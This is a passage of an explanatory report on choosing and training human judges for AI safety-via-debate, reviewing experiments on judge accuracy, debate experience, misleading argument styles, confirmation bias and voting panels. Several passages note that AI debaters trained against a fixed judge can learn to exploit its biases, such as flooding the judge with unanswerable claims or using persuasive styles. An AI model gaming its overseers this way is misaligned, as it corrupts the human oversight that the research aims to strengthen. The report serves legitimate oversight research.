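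Inattention is a problem for the case in favour of debaters, since keeping track of arguments is supposed to be their strength. Stopping early is easier to understand, since tournament judges don't decide when a debate ends and so get no practice at deciding. In two more debates, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides, before anyone could answer the new reasoning. These errors contributed to a third of the wrong verdicts. Requiring one more round in both situations would prevent them, as Michael and colleagues point out, and would do so whether or not the judge had ever debated.

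Judges usually voted against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, although they had been told only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Under the 2018 proposal, a debater caught lying should lose, but this experiment left that rule out because even an honest debater might misread the story. Voting this way sometimes misled judges, either because an honest debater had made a mistake or because the dishonest one had made an honest statement look false. In at least one debate, the person defending the right answer lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

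### How much the judges differed

The best two judges decided 36 human debates between them and got every one right. Each judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. This might suggest that a developer should find more people like them.

Part of this is luck, however. Each judge decided only about eight debates on average. If 19 equally good judges each decided eight debates and were right 86% of the time, we would expect five or six to finish with perfect records. And if we rank people by their results, those same results will always make the top half look better than they are.

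Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates lasting differences between judges from luck. In human debates, judges differed in ability by a useful amount, but far less than their raw records suggest. The model gives each judge an ability *x*, and the chance of a correct verdict is 1/(1 + e^−*x*). The average ability was 1.8, or 86% accuracy, and the variance between judges was 0.2, a standard deviation of about 0.45. A judge one standard deviation above average (2.25) is right about 90% of the time, and one the same distance below (1.35) is right about 79% of the time.

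The top pair of judges, who got 36 verdicts out of 36 right, were probably better than average, because two average judges chosen in advance would do that only about once in 250 attempts. The result is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been chosen in advance, since several other pairs could have come out on top. If each of them judged 18 debates, the best estimate of each one's true accuracy under the fitted model is about 90%. To find out whether they were exceptional, the researchers would have had to pick them using one set of debates and test them on another.

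The record also provides little evidence about debating, because both of the top judges belonged to the research team, and only half of the team's participants had debate experience. The two judges also knew the experiment unusually well, which might have helped them more than competitive debating would.

Differences between judges seem to matter less when the adviser has an opponent. In human consultancies, the same model estimates that a judge one standard deviation above average is right about 86% of the time, and a judge one standard deviation below average about 60%. In GPT-4's consultancies the figures are 97% and 52%, though these estimates come from only 76 sessions. If this pattern is real, a developer should care more about who the judge is in a consultancy, where the judge has to question the adviser alone, than in a debate, where the opponent does some of the questioning.

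### Judges recruited for other reasons

Researchers at the same university had run two earlier experiments with questions from QuALITY. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 194 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. These workers had all scored at least 90% on a short reading test. The researchers did not select them for debate experience, though some may have had it.

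These judges had 90 seconds with the whole story. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations chosen to support each answer, and some saw the story, the quotations and a short written argument for each side. Accuracy was 63% to 70% with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Quotations raised it to 72% to 74%, but adding the arguments didn't raise it further, with accuracy at 68% to 72%.

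Parrish and colleagues found that the arguments still had some influence on judges. Every ten extra words in the argument for an answer made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose it, although arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long. In a survey of 91 of the judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, in some cases after finding them misleading. Those 21 were as accurate as the judges who used the arguments.

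People who did well in one condition tended to do well in the others, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.43. The correlation was highest between judging with the story alone and judging with everything. No one was arguing in the story-only condition, so much of the shared ability was probably skill at searching a text quickly. Practice raised accuracy by about four points, mostly after the first 20 questions.

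That experiment had no back-and-forth between debaters, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also chose their judges more carefully. Applicants on the freelancing site Upwork had to explain whether they found logic or evidence more helpful in assessing an argument, and write a short persuasive story about their favourite fruit. The researchers hired 32 of the 144 applicants, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers, then kept the 16 who were most accurate in a pilot.

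These judges had up to five minutes with the story for each decision, and could abstain. When the bonuses gave them little reason to abstain, they were right 75% of the time without arguments and 72% after reading arguments and rebuttals, not a significant difference. Excluding abstentions, they were right 81% and 78% of the time. When Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses so that judges should abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, accuracy on the questions they answered was 83% with or without arguments. Some judges said in a survey that they had avoided abstaining because they didn't like to seem indecisive. The clearer incentive partly overcame this reluctance, and judges didn't need debate experience for it to work.

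The closest match to the New York experiment is a later one by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), described in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They hid the stories from the judges and had GPT-4-Turbo argue both sides. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another model chose the most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words, and software checked the quotations.

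Khan and colleagues recruited 30 online workers for fluent English and strong general reasoning. The workers spent a week judging easier questions and learning the answers, then a week judging hard questions without learning the answers. The researchers removed those who disagreed most with the others and those who explained their decisions poorly, which left 21. The researchers didn't use known answers to decide whom to remove, because a developer wouldn't have any in real use. They later found that ranking workers by agreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

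Selecting judges by how often they agreed with the majority worked here because the majority was usually right, so judges who often disagreed with it must often have been wrong. The same method would favor the wrong judges on questions where most judges share a mistake.

The 21 judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Judges were equally accurate in debates whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. This is a reason to doubt that a former competitor's skill at cross-examination would help a judge much when each debater already has an opponent, although these judges may not have been skilled questioners.

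As in New York, judges differed less in debates than in consultancies. Unlike the New York judges, they were underconfident in debates. They had spent an hour or two on a calibration game, and the software capped their reported confidence at 95%, so we can't attribute this difference in confidence to their background.

### Why the scores don't show the effect of debate experience

| Experiment | Judges | What they saw | Accuracy with arguments |
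|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers who passed a reading test | Whole story for 90 seconds, one human argument per side | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 freelancers, the best of 32 | Whole story for up to five minutes, human arguments and rebuttals | 78%, leaving out abstentions |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, 15 with debate experience | Quotations only, human debates of any length | 84% |
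| Khan and colleagues | 21 online workers chosen from 30 | Quotations only, AI debates of three rounds | 88% |

These rows don't establish that debaters are better or worse judges. The first three, taken alone, might suggest that they are better, and the last that they are worse.

The judges in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues could read part of the story, so they needed the debaters less. They also couldn't ask questions, and no one could prolong the debate until the judge was satisfied. Michael and colleagues think these differences explain why debate helped in their experiment but not in the earlier ones. They add that the accuracy figures aren't comparable, partly because they selected their questions differently from Parrish and colleagues.

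The experiment with AI debaters is more similar, but its judges read different debates. Those debates had a fixed length, so the judges couldn't stop after one round, as some of the New York judges did. The judges in the AI experiment were also trained and selected, while the New York judges learned from feedback after every debate and discussed their mistakes in group sessions. The difference between 84% and 88% could be chance, since the margin of error for 154 debates is about six points either way.

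In Khan and colleagues' study, 12% of debate verdicts were wrong, and they attributed 25% of those errors to inattention, so inattention contributed to a mistake in about 3% of debates. In New York, it contributed to a mistake in nine of 154 debates, or 6%. These rates don't support the idea that debaters are more attentive, but different people tagged the errors, and the AI debates may have been easier to follow.

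Comparing judges within the New York experiment would avoid most of these problems, but it had too few non-debaters. If the four people without competitive experience judged as often as the others, they decided about 32 of the 154 debates. Their accuracy would have to differ from the debaters' by about 15 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Three of the four were also researchers on the project, so even a difference that large might reflect their familiarity with the task.

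Michael and colleagues released their data, so researchers could make a better comparison by giving the same debate transcripts to new judges with and without debate experience. They would have to remove the original judges' comments, because these often reveal which answer the judge was leaning toward. Khan and colleagues removed the judge's last comment for this reason when they used the transcripts to train an AI judge. The new judges couldn't ask their own questions, but this may not matter much, since questioning made no difference to accuracy in the AI debates.

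## What sways judges of AI arguments, and whether debate experience protects them

At least one experiment has had a mixed group of people judge AI debates with known answers and asked how much debate experience they had. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026, researchers at Brown University recruited 369 judges online. Misleading styles of argument moved verdicts towards the side that used them, and judges with more debate experience seemed no better at resisting them. This is probably the most direct evidence on whether debaters judge AI arguments better, but the study was too small to rule out a useful advantage.

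### How the study separated style from truth

The debates were about four short detective stories, including one about a missing diamond necklace. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often thought guilty. Each judge read one debate of six speeches, without seeing the story or asking questions, and then decided which accusation was right.

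For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a misleading style. Some speeches were long-winded, some used needless legal or forensic jargon, and some relied on a fallacy such as a false dilemma. Others kept returning to facts from the opening speeches to exploit anchoring, people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. Each style appeared equally often on the correct and incorrect sides, so if style had no influence, judges should have chosen the styled side about half the time.

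Judges chose the speaker who used a misleading style 59% of the time. The Brown researchers estimated the effect of the style at 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a misleading style, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The difference is about 17 points, and half of it is each side's gain from using the style.

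In the plain debates, though, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, so a misleading style seems to have helped second speakers a lot but first speakers not at all. This difference may be partly chance, since only 72 people judged plain debates, but it makes the size of the effect less certain.

No single style had a statistically significant effect. The estimates were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for length. Only 72 to 76 people judged each style, so a true effect of 8.6 points would reach significance only about a third of the time. The differences between the styles could also easily be due to chance, so we can't tell which one judges most need to guard against.

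### What the shift means for AI debate

The 8.6 points doesn't estimate how much style matters in ordinary AI debates, because the researchers kept a styled debate only if at least one of six AI judges moved towards the styled side and none moved away. The long-winded speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, and a judge who gives weight to that isn't necessarily making a mistake.

A bigger limitation is that nobody answered the misleading speeches. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals but left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent was still replying to the plain version. In a real AI debate, the opponent could point out a false dilemma or restate a paragraph of jargon in one sentence. The study is therefore a fair test of how well judges resist misleading presentation without help, but it probably exaggerates the risk to AI debate as a whole.

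Even a small bias matters, because AI systems trained against a fixed judge can learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses. Judges were right about 51% of the time in both the plain and the styled debates, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this bias.

An accuracy of 51% is barely better than guessing. Yet an AI judge had scored the debates on a rubric adapted from Public Forum tournaments, and both sides had to earn at least 27 out of 30, a score rated excellent. So a debate can meet a tournament's standards and still leave judges with almost no idea who is right. The judges in New York and those recruited by Khan and colleagues did far better, but they could rely on verified quotations.

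Some evidence suggests that good presentation alone doesn't win debates. In *This House Debates AI*, the language model Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates, each rated by five people. The model generally scored higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on most measures of substance. It won 51.2% of the time. If raters had mainly rewarded presentation, it would probably have won more often.

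These debates had no known answers, so they don't show whether the raters found the truth. The raters' own opinions also tended to move towards the side they had picked as the winner. Perhaps they came to believe whoever argued better, or perhaps they voted for whoever had convinced them. Either way, they don't seem to have separated who argued better from which side they agreed with, as tournament judges must.

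### Speaking first

The Brown judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was larger, at 75% against 32%. The researchers treat this as an advantage for the first speaker, but the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two stories and always spoke second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

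With only four stories, that could easily happen by luck. Even if order made no difference, there would be a one-in-six chance that the two stories in which the true side spoke first were also the two easiest. The reported *p*-value, below 0.001, is much too small because it treats each of the 369 verdicts as separate evidence about speaking order.

The AI judges' results weakly suggest that speaking order did matter to people. On the plain debates, the AI judges were right 5 times out of 12 for the two stories in which the true side spoke first, and 8 times out of 12 for the other two, so the first pair wasn't easier for them. To settle the question, researchers would have to produce every debate in both orders.

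### Debate experience

*A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, an earlier paper by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, recommended recording judges' expertise, and the Brown study did so. Participants separately rated their experience of taking part in debates and of judging them. They also rated their familiarity with detective stories and with the misleading style they had seen.

Accuracy did not rise with either kind of debate experience, and neither kind consistently protected judges against the misleading styles. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* shows the uncertainty in these two findings only as shaded bands on a chart, and its text gives no group sizes or confidence intervals for them. The only number the text reports for debate experience is *p* = 0.077, for a curved pattern in which people with moderate judging experience followed the styled side more often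 than people with either little or a lot.

That pattern resembles Buckley and Tedja's impression of moderately experienced tournament judges. But it isn't statistically significant, and any study that looks at this many relationships is likely to find a few suggestive patterns by chance. People who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for people who knew them least (*p* = 0.048), but this could also be due to chance. The study made at least eight comparisons, across four kinds of experience and two outcomes, and chance alone would produce a result that strong in at least one of them about a third of the time.

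If a quarter of the judges had substantial debate experience, their accuracy would have to differ from everyone else's by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. The study was even less able to detect resistance to style. Even if the experienced judges had been completely immune, choosing the styled side exactly half the time, the study would probably have missed the difference.

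The debates may also have hidden any advantage from debate experience. When judges as a group do barely better than guessing, the speeches may contain little that a skilled judge could use. And participants rated their own experience of structured arguments, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean years of competitive debate.

The result is still weak evidence against both a large benefit and serious harm. If debate experience made people much better or much worse judges of AI arguments, we would expect at least a visible trend in 369 verdicts. The researchers have released the participants' responses, so anyone can calculate the missing group sizes and intervals.

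Knowing about the misleading style didn't help either. Each extra point of familiarity on a seven-point scale left the odds of choosing the styled side unchanged (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.14). Over the six steps from the bottom of the scale to the top, that interval is consistent with the odds falling by more than half or more than doubling.

### The judges who resisted

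After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed any biased arguing and which side was responsible. In the styled debates, 55% of judges reported noticing biased arguing, but so did 49% in the plain debates. Only 88 of the 297 people who judged styled debates correctly named the styled side. Those 88 ruled for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest.

However, they were no more accurate about the culprit, at 52% compared with 51%. The styled side was right in half of the debates, so people who distrust it will reject true accusations as well as false ones. Resisting the style would still be useful in AI debate, because a system gains nothing from a style that judges ignore. But to become more accurate, judges also have to assess the argument apart from its presentation.

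We also can't be sure that noticing the style caused people to resist it. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid putting judges on their guard. Someone who has just rejected a side may be more likely to call it biased. The randomised experiments by Appel and colleagues are better evidence that people can learn to recognise manipulation, though they didn't test this in debates.

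Judges could also explain their decisions, and 242 did so in English. The 56 whose main reason was physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But 53 of the 56 had judged one of the two easier stories. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the others (63% against 76%). The whole advantage comes from the story about the necklace, where judges who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases and the others in 4 of 16.

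In that story, heel marks in the carpet pointed to the culprit, while the wrong side emphasized an innocent colonel's large pockets. People who considered who had the opportunity to hide a necklace usually accused the colonel. This may show only that physical evidence helps when the decisive clue is physical. Relying on physical evidence didn't protect judges from style, since those who did so still chose the styled side 69% of the time.

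Judges who looked for contradictions might have done better. Nine judges cited an inconsistency as their main reason, and all nine were right. Eight of them had judged styled debates, and only two of the eight chose the styled side. But all nine had the story that judges found easiest, and nine people are too few to support any conclusion.

The Brown study recorded both debate experience and these habits, but did not report whether they went together. Debaters do learn to find contradictions in an opponent's case and to name fallacies, and the British Parliamentary rule about unexplained technical terms would have helped against the jargon-filled speeches. Debaters also learn to ask for evidence, but in policy debate this mostly means quotations from published sources. Nothing in the rules would teach a judge to give heel marks more weight than large pockets.

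The explanations also provide a small test of the worry that debaters will judge the performance instead of the truth. Thirteen people wrote only about the quality of the arguments, as a tournament judge might, while 155 were trying to identify the culprit. After accounting for the difficulty of the stories, there was no clear relationship between people's approach and their accuracy. But with only 13 people in one group, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

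Judges' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had resisted the styling. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In the styled debates, each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds of choosing the styled side, though this was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). A developer who gave more weight to confident verdicts might therefore reward misleading presentation more.

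### Beliefs that judges bring with them

To study judges with strong views, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and in others a single copy acted as a consultant. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind, covering 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers.

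Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. After consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points among sceptics. The advantage among sceptics isn't statistically significant by itself, and the difference between the two groups could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). The conference abstract of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also covers claims about climate change, and reports an overall advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points.

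Many of these judges gave up correct answers too easily, despite their strong beliefs. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, judges with mainstream beliefs kept it only 39.5% of the time, and sceptics 60.9%. Judges with mainstream beliefs who started with the right answer abandoned it in 36% of consultancies but only 13% of debates, where an opponent argued the other side.

Rahman and colleagues chose judges for their beliefs, so the study bears only indirectly on debate experience. It does suggest that an opposing debater can provide some of the protection expected from debate training. Practice at setting aside one's own opinion should matter most when that opinion would otherwise decide the verdict. In these debates, judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs ended up about equally accurate, although nobody had taught either group to be neutral.

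But the test was easier than it sounds. The two groups also started out about equally accurate, so a person's general outlook on COVID-19 did little to predict whether they would be right about a particular claim. The researchers deliberately chose claims that were hard for everyone. A tougher test would use claims on which one group starts out confidently wrong. The debaters also relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely on stories or appeals to emotion, so the judges didn't have to resist much manipulation.

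Judges were better calibrated after debate than after consultancy, in which they heard a single adviser, but they were still overconfident. On a version of the Brier score where lower is better, they averaged 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and considerably worse after consultancy.

### Trusting an AI system that is usually right

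Judges may also have beliefs about the AI system. Unlike the advisers in consultancy experiments, real AI systems are usually right, which makes it reasonable to trust them and harder to notice when they are wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on this situation. Both tested habits that debaters claim to have, but neither used a full AI debate or compared people with and without debate experience.

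In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. They could question an AI system that, when asked directly, was right about three of the four. Half the people first read an argument for each of the two possible answers. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which wasn't a significant difference. Anyone who accepted all the AI system's answers would have been right 75% of the time.

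Seeing both sides did make people trust the AI system's answer less. An exploratory analysis found that it made them more accurate when the answer was wrong, but that was only a quarter of cases. Seeing both sides also made their calibration worse. This is a problem for anyone who hopes debaters will be useful sceptics, because when a system is usually right, a sceptical judge can improve on it only by knowing when to doubt it.

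Each participant had one question on which the AI system's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 still got that question right. Forty of them did so by drawing out a contradiction or piecing together the right answer from the system's replies to other questions. For another 20, the system gave the right answer during the conversation. All participants had received advice on how to question the system, including asking for relevant facts before asking for an answer, so short instructions may teach part of what people learn from cross-examination. Participants who scored higher on a numeracy test were slightly more accurate (a correlation of 0.25), though this relationship disappeared in some analyses.

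People who ask more questions don't always judge better. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed conversations from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using an AI system did better than people or the system alone. On factual questions, people who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages. They may have succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and trusting the system when they didn't, a strategy that works only while people know things the system doesn't. People may also have asked more questions when they were already unsure.

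The second experiment, which also appears in the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, gave people much more time. 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

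The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%, again no better than accepting GPT-4's answer every time. Where GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Experience in medicine, law or invented languages also made no significant difference.

On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Some of the increase could be reasonable if people had at first trusted GPT-4 less than its accuracy justified. But participants' explanations suggest that they often treated finding no evidence against an answer as support for it. One person who became more confident in a wrong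 answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

That closely resembles the tournament convention of accepting unanswered arguments, except that here there was no opponent to answer. A non-expert's failed 20-minute search is much weaker evidence for a claim than a strong debater's failure to rebut it. Competitive debaters might do better because they are used to preparing both sides, and would perhaps spend ten of the 20 minutes building the best case against GPT-4's answer. They might also do worse, if they are used to accepting whatever nobody has disputed. An experiment could test this by giving debaters and non-debaters the same questions and recording what each group searched for.

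## How to choose and train human judges for AI oversight

Developers who want to use AI debate have to choose judges before anyone has settled whether debate experience helps. If it does, they should recruit from debating societies. If it makes people worse judges, they should turn debaters away or train them out of the habits responsible. If other qualities matter more, they should ignore debate experience and test every applicant on debates about questions with known answers.

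Testing prospective judges is a good policy whether debate skill helps or hurts, because bad judges will fail unless the test misses their weakness. Suppose former policy debaters judge most debates well but believe any claim that nobody answers. They will pass a test in which the honest side answers everything, and an AI system trained on their verdicts may learn to make more claims than its opponent can answer. Some test debates should therefore leave a false claim unanswered. Others should come in pairs that differ only in style, since misleading styles changed verdicts in the Brown University study but not overall accuracy.

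### How long a selection test has to be

Suppose one applicant judges 80% of debates correctly and another judges 90% correctly. If passing a test requires judging at least 18 of 20 debates correctly, the weaker applicant has about a one-in-five chance of passing, and the stronger one has about a one-in-three chance of failing.

To tell the two judges apart more reliably, the developer needs roughly (7*z*)² debates, where *z* depends on how often the developer is willing to be wrong. The 7 is the sum of the standard deviations of a single verdict, 0.4 for the weaker judge and 0.3 for the stronger, divided by the gap of 0.1. For a 10% chance of either mistake, *z* is 1.28 and the test takes about 80 debates, or 20 to 27 hours at 15 to 20 minutes per verdict. For a 5% chance, *z* is 1.64 and the test takes about 130 debates, or 33 to 43 hours.

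That is a lot to ask of an applicant who may not be hired. But a developer hiring a group doesn't need to classify every applicant correctly, as long as the people it hires are more accurate on average. If applicants differ as much as the New York judges seem to have, a typical one will be right about 86% of the time. Testing each applicant on 20 debates and hiring the top fifth would raise that to about 90%, and testing each on 80 debates would raise it only to about 91%. If debaters were two percentage points more accurate than other people, hiring only debaters, without testing them, would improve accuracy by just those two points.

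These figures assume that all applicants judge equally hard debates. If the difficulty varies, the developer could adapt the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. Kumar, Goekjian and Coates (2014), in *Introducing Elo Ratings in British Parliamentary Debating*, proposed it for debaters, who would gain more points for beating a strong team than a weak one. To use it for judges, the developer would also rate each debate's difficulty. Under the proposed formula, a judge rated 1,500 has a 76% chance of getting a debate rated 1,300 right. The judge gains about 8 points for a right answer and loses about 24 for a wrong one. On a debate rated 1,500, the same judge gains or loses 16 points.

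Judges also need retesting as AI systems become more persuasive. A developer can retest them by hiding debates with known answers among the ordinary ones, so that judges don't know when they are being tested.

### How tournaments test, train and rank judges

Debate tournaments have to train and rank judges without known correct answers. WUDC's *Training Resources* include a five-module video course for new judges, made for the 2021 championship, and a 2022 programme with workshops and model debates. WSDC, which runs the schools championship, gave its judges a test in 2019 and teaches them to track the debate, identify and rank the issues, work out who won each, and decide the winner.

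Under the 2015 manual of the World Universities Debating Championships, organisers may class someone with little judging experience as a trainee. Trainees take notes, rank the teams and join the panel's discussion, but they have no vote. Most become full judges after one or two rounds, especially if other judges give them good feedback.

Organisers decide which judges get the important debates partly from feedback by debaters and fellow judges. Tabbycat's *Adjudicator Feedback*, a guide to software for running tournaments, explains how to combine this feedback with the organisers' own rating:

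overall score = (1 − *w*) × base score + *w* × average feedback,

where *w* is the weight on feedback, which organisers often raise as the tournament goes on. A judge with a base score of 5 and average feedback of 2 gets 3.5 when *w* is 0.5, and 2.75 when it is 0.75.

This method depends on the quality of the feedback. Cimerman, Worsley and Beerthuis, who helped run a European championship, reported in *Making Judge Feedback More Representative* (2014) that teams' ratings of judges varied with the teams' own results. Winning teams gave almost entirely positive ratings, and teams that came last gave the lowest possible rating more often than any other. A developer who knows the correct answers can use accuracy, a much better measure, and shouldn't rank judges by how satisfied anyone is with their explanations.

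The trainee system from debate tournaments would work well in AI debate. Until new judges pass the selection test, they could give verdicts that don't affect the AI systems' training. Tournament judges also have to compare teams point by point when they explain a decision, and the same requirement would help a developer find out why a judge went wrong. The instruction to judge as an ordinary voter without specialist knowledge shouldn't carry over.

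It is also unclear how much tournament training and experience change a judge's verdicts. In *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges* (2014), Barnes and McPartlon had 40 people with no competitive debating experience judge the same British Parliamentary debates as about 16 elite judges. Most of the elite judges had judged knockout rounds at a world championship. The newcomers were staff, faculty and strong students at an American college, and had half an hour of instruction. Because the motions had no known answers, the study can show only how far the judges' verdicts agreed.

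Everyone ranked the four teams before discussing the debate with their panel. Two newcomers on the same panel disagreed about which team was better in an average of 2.2 of the six possible pairs. Two elite judges disagreed in an average of 2.0 pairs, and two random rankings would disagree in an average of 3. The difference between newcomers and elite judges wasn't statistically significant. The three elite judges on a panel never all gave the same initial ranking.

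After discussion, panels of newcomers and panels of elite judges disagreed about at most one pair of teams in 44% of cases, but two of the four finalists would have been different if the newcomers had decided the results. In five debates with two panels of newcomers, those panels disagreed with each other on an average of about 0.8 pairs and with the elite panel on about 1.4. This suggests that elite judges use somewhat different standards, though five debates are too few to be sure. Most of the elite judges probably also knew who the teams were, while the newcomers didn't.

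Both groups were harder on the first of the four teams to speak and favoured the last, and the newcomers did so more strongly. So that bias, if it is one, doesn't come from debating culture. The study gives developers little reason to expect experienced tournament judges to reach much more consistent verdicts than other educated people.

### Training for AI debate

Most of the evidence on training comes from people chosen without regard to debate experience, so it doesn't show whether debaters need different training from everyone else.

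Trainers can easily give judges feedback after every verdict as long as the answers are known. Practice helped some of Parrish and colleagues' judges a little, but feedback alone did little to improve people's ability to detect lies. Judges may learn more if they are also shown which argument they overlooked. A trainer can point to that argument in a written transcript more easily than to a cue in a liar's tone of voice.

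Calibration practice takes little time. A short course in probability helped forecasters. Khan and colleagues gave judges some practice, and those judges weren't overconfident in debates. The New York judges were overconfident despite regular feedback, so debaters may need this practice as much as anyone.

A checklist breaks a verdict into smaller questions, such as whether each side answered the other's main argument and whether a quotation supports the point it is used for. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out when smaller checks help a person reviewing a single AI system's claim. In their procedure, the reviewer accepts the claim once it has passed enough checks and rejects it as soon as it fails one. Reviewers can do small checks reliably when one big check would be too hard, but each extra check adds another chance of rejecting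 a true claim by mistake.

Even a low rate of reviewer error can matter when a claim takes many checks to test. Suppose an AI system claims that a very long timetable contains no clashes, but 5% of the entries clash with another. A reviewer who checks entries at random needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding a clash. If the timetable is correct but the reviewer misreads 1% of entries as clashes, there is a 45% chance that the reviewer will wrongly reject it after 59 checks.

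A judge should use a checklist to decide where to look, and shouldn't rule against a side because of one failed item. The World Universities Debating Championships similarly tell judges not to put a team last just because its proposal left some questions open. Zhang and colleagues tested their procedure only with AI models in both roles, and the results varied between models and tasks. They also cite an experiment in which each person saw a single step of an argument. People caught some of the invalid arguments, but their combined verdict was unreliable, which is a reason to let every judge read the whole debate.

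Requiring an extra round before the verdict would deal with judges who stop too early. If it had corrected every wrong New York verdict in which the judge stopped after one round or just after switching sides, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%. The real gain would be smaller, because some of those judges would have stayed wrong and a persuasive liar could have changed the minds of judges who were right.

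A developer can try telling former debaters to drop tournament conventions. Barnes and McPartlon told their newcomers to "set aside everything you think you know about what competitive debate should be" and to accept or reject a claim as an ordinary educated person would, whether or not another debater had refuted it. This clearly rules out automatically believing unanswered claims, but people who have never judged a tournament have no such habit to drop, and the study had no group without the instructions. To find out whether experienced judges can follow such instructions, a developer could give them test debates containing false unanswered claims before and after the instructions.

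### Panels

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published by Carro and colleagues in October 2026, tested single judges and panels. It analyses 507 verdicts from five experiments with people recruited online. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development. One question was whether the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights or had only funded research into them. In the debates, two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The study didn't compare competitive debaters with other people, so it offers only indirect evidence about debate experience.

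The main result, from 92 of the 507 verdicts, is that debate helped people tell true from false. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, and of the 38 who began with the right answer, only 4 switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, with 80 people, about four in ten switched answers, regardless of whether they had begun right or wrong. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

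Still, 57.6% accuracy is too low to rely on. With 92 people, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the true figure could be no better than guessing. The improvement also looks large partly because accuracy began below 50%, so switching to random guesses would have raised it by almost nine points.

To study voting, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately judged the same debate. Under majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Under confidence-weighted voting, in which one judge with a confidence of 90 outvotes two with 40 each, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. After the debate, weighting produced only two more correct groups than majority voting, 47 instead of 45.

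Most of the improvement came from the debate, not the voting. Single judges in a pooled sample were already right 61.3% of the time after the debate. If three judges of that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 67% of the time. The actual majority did worse, perhaps by chance or perhaps because people who read the same debate tended to make the same mistake.

Confidence somewhat predicted accuracy. In the pooled sample, verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. Those with at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts reached that level. A developer could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to more judges. But the most confident judges in the Brown University study were right less than half the time, so the developer should first use questions with known answers to check that more confident verdicts are more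 often right.

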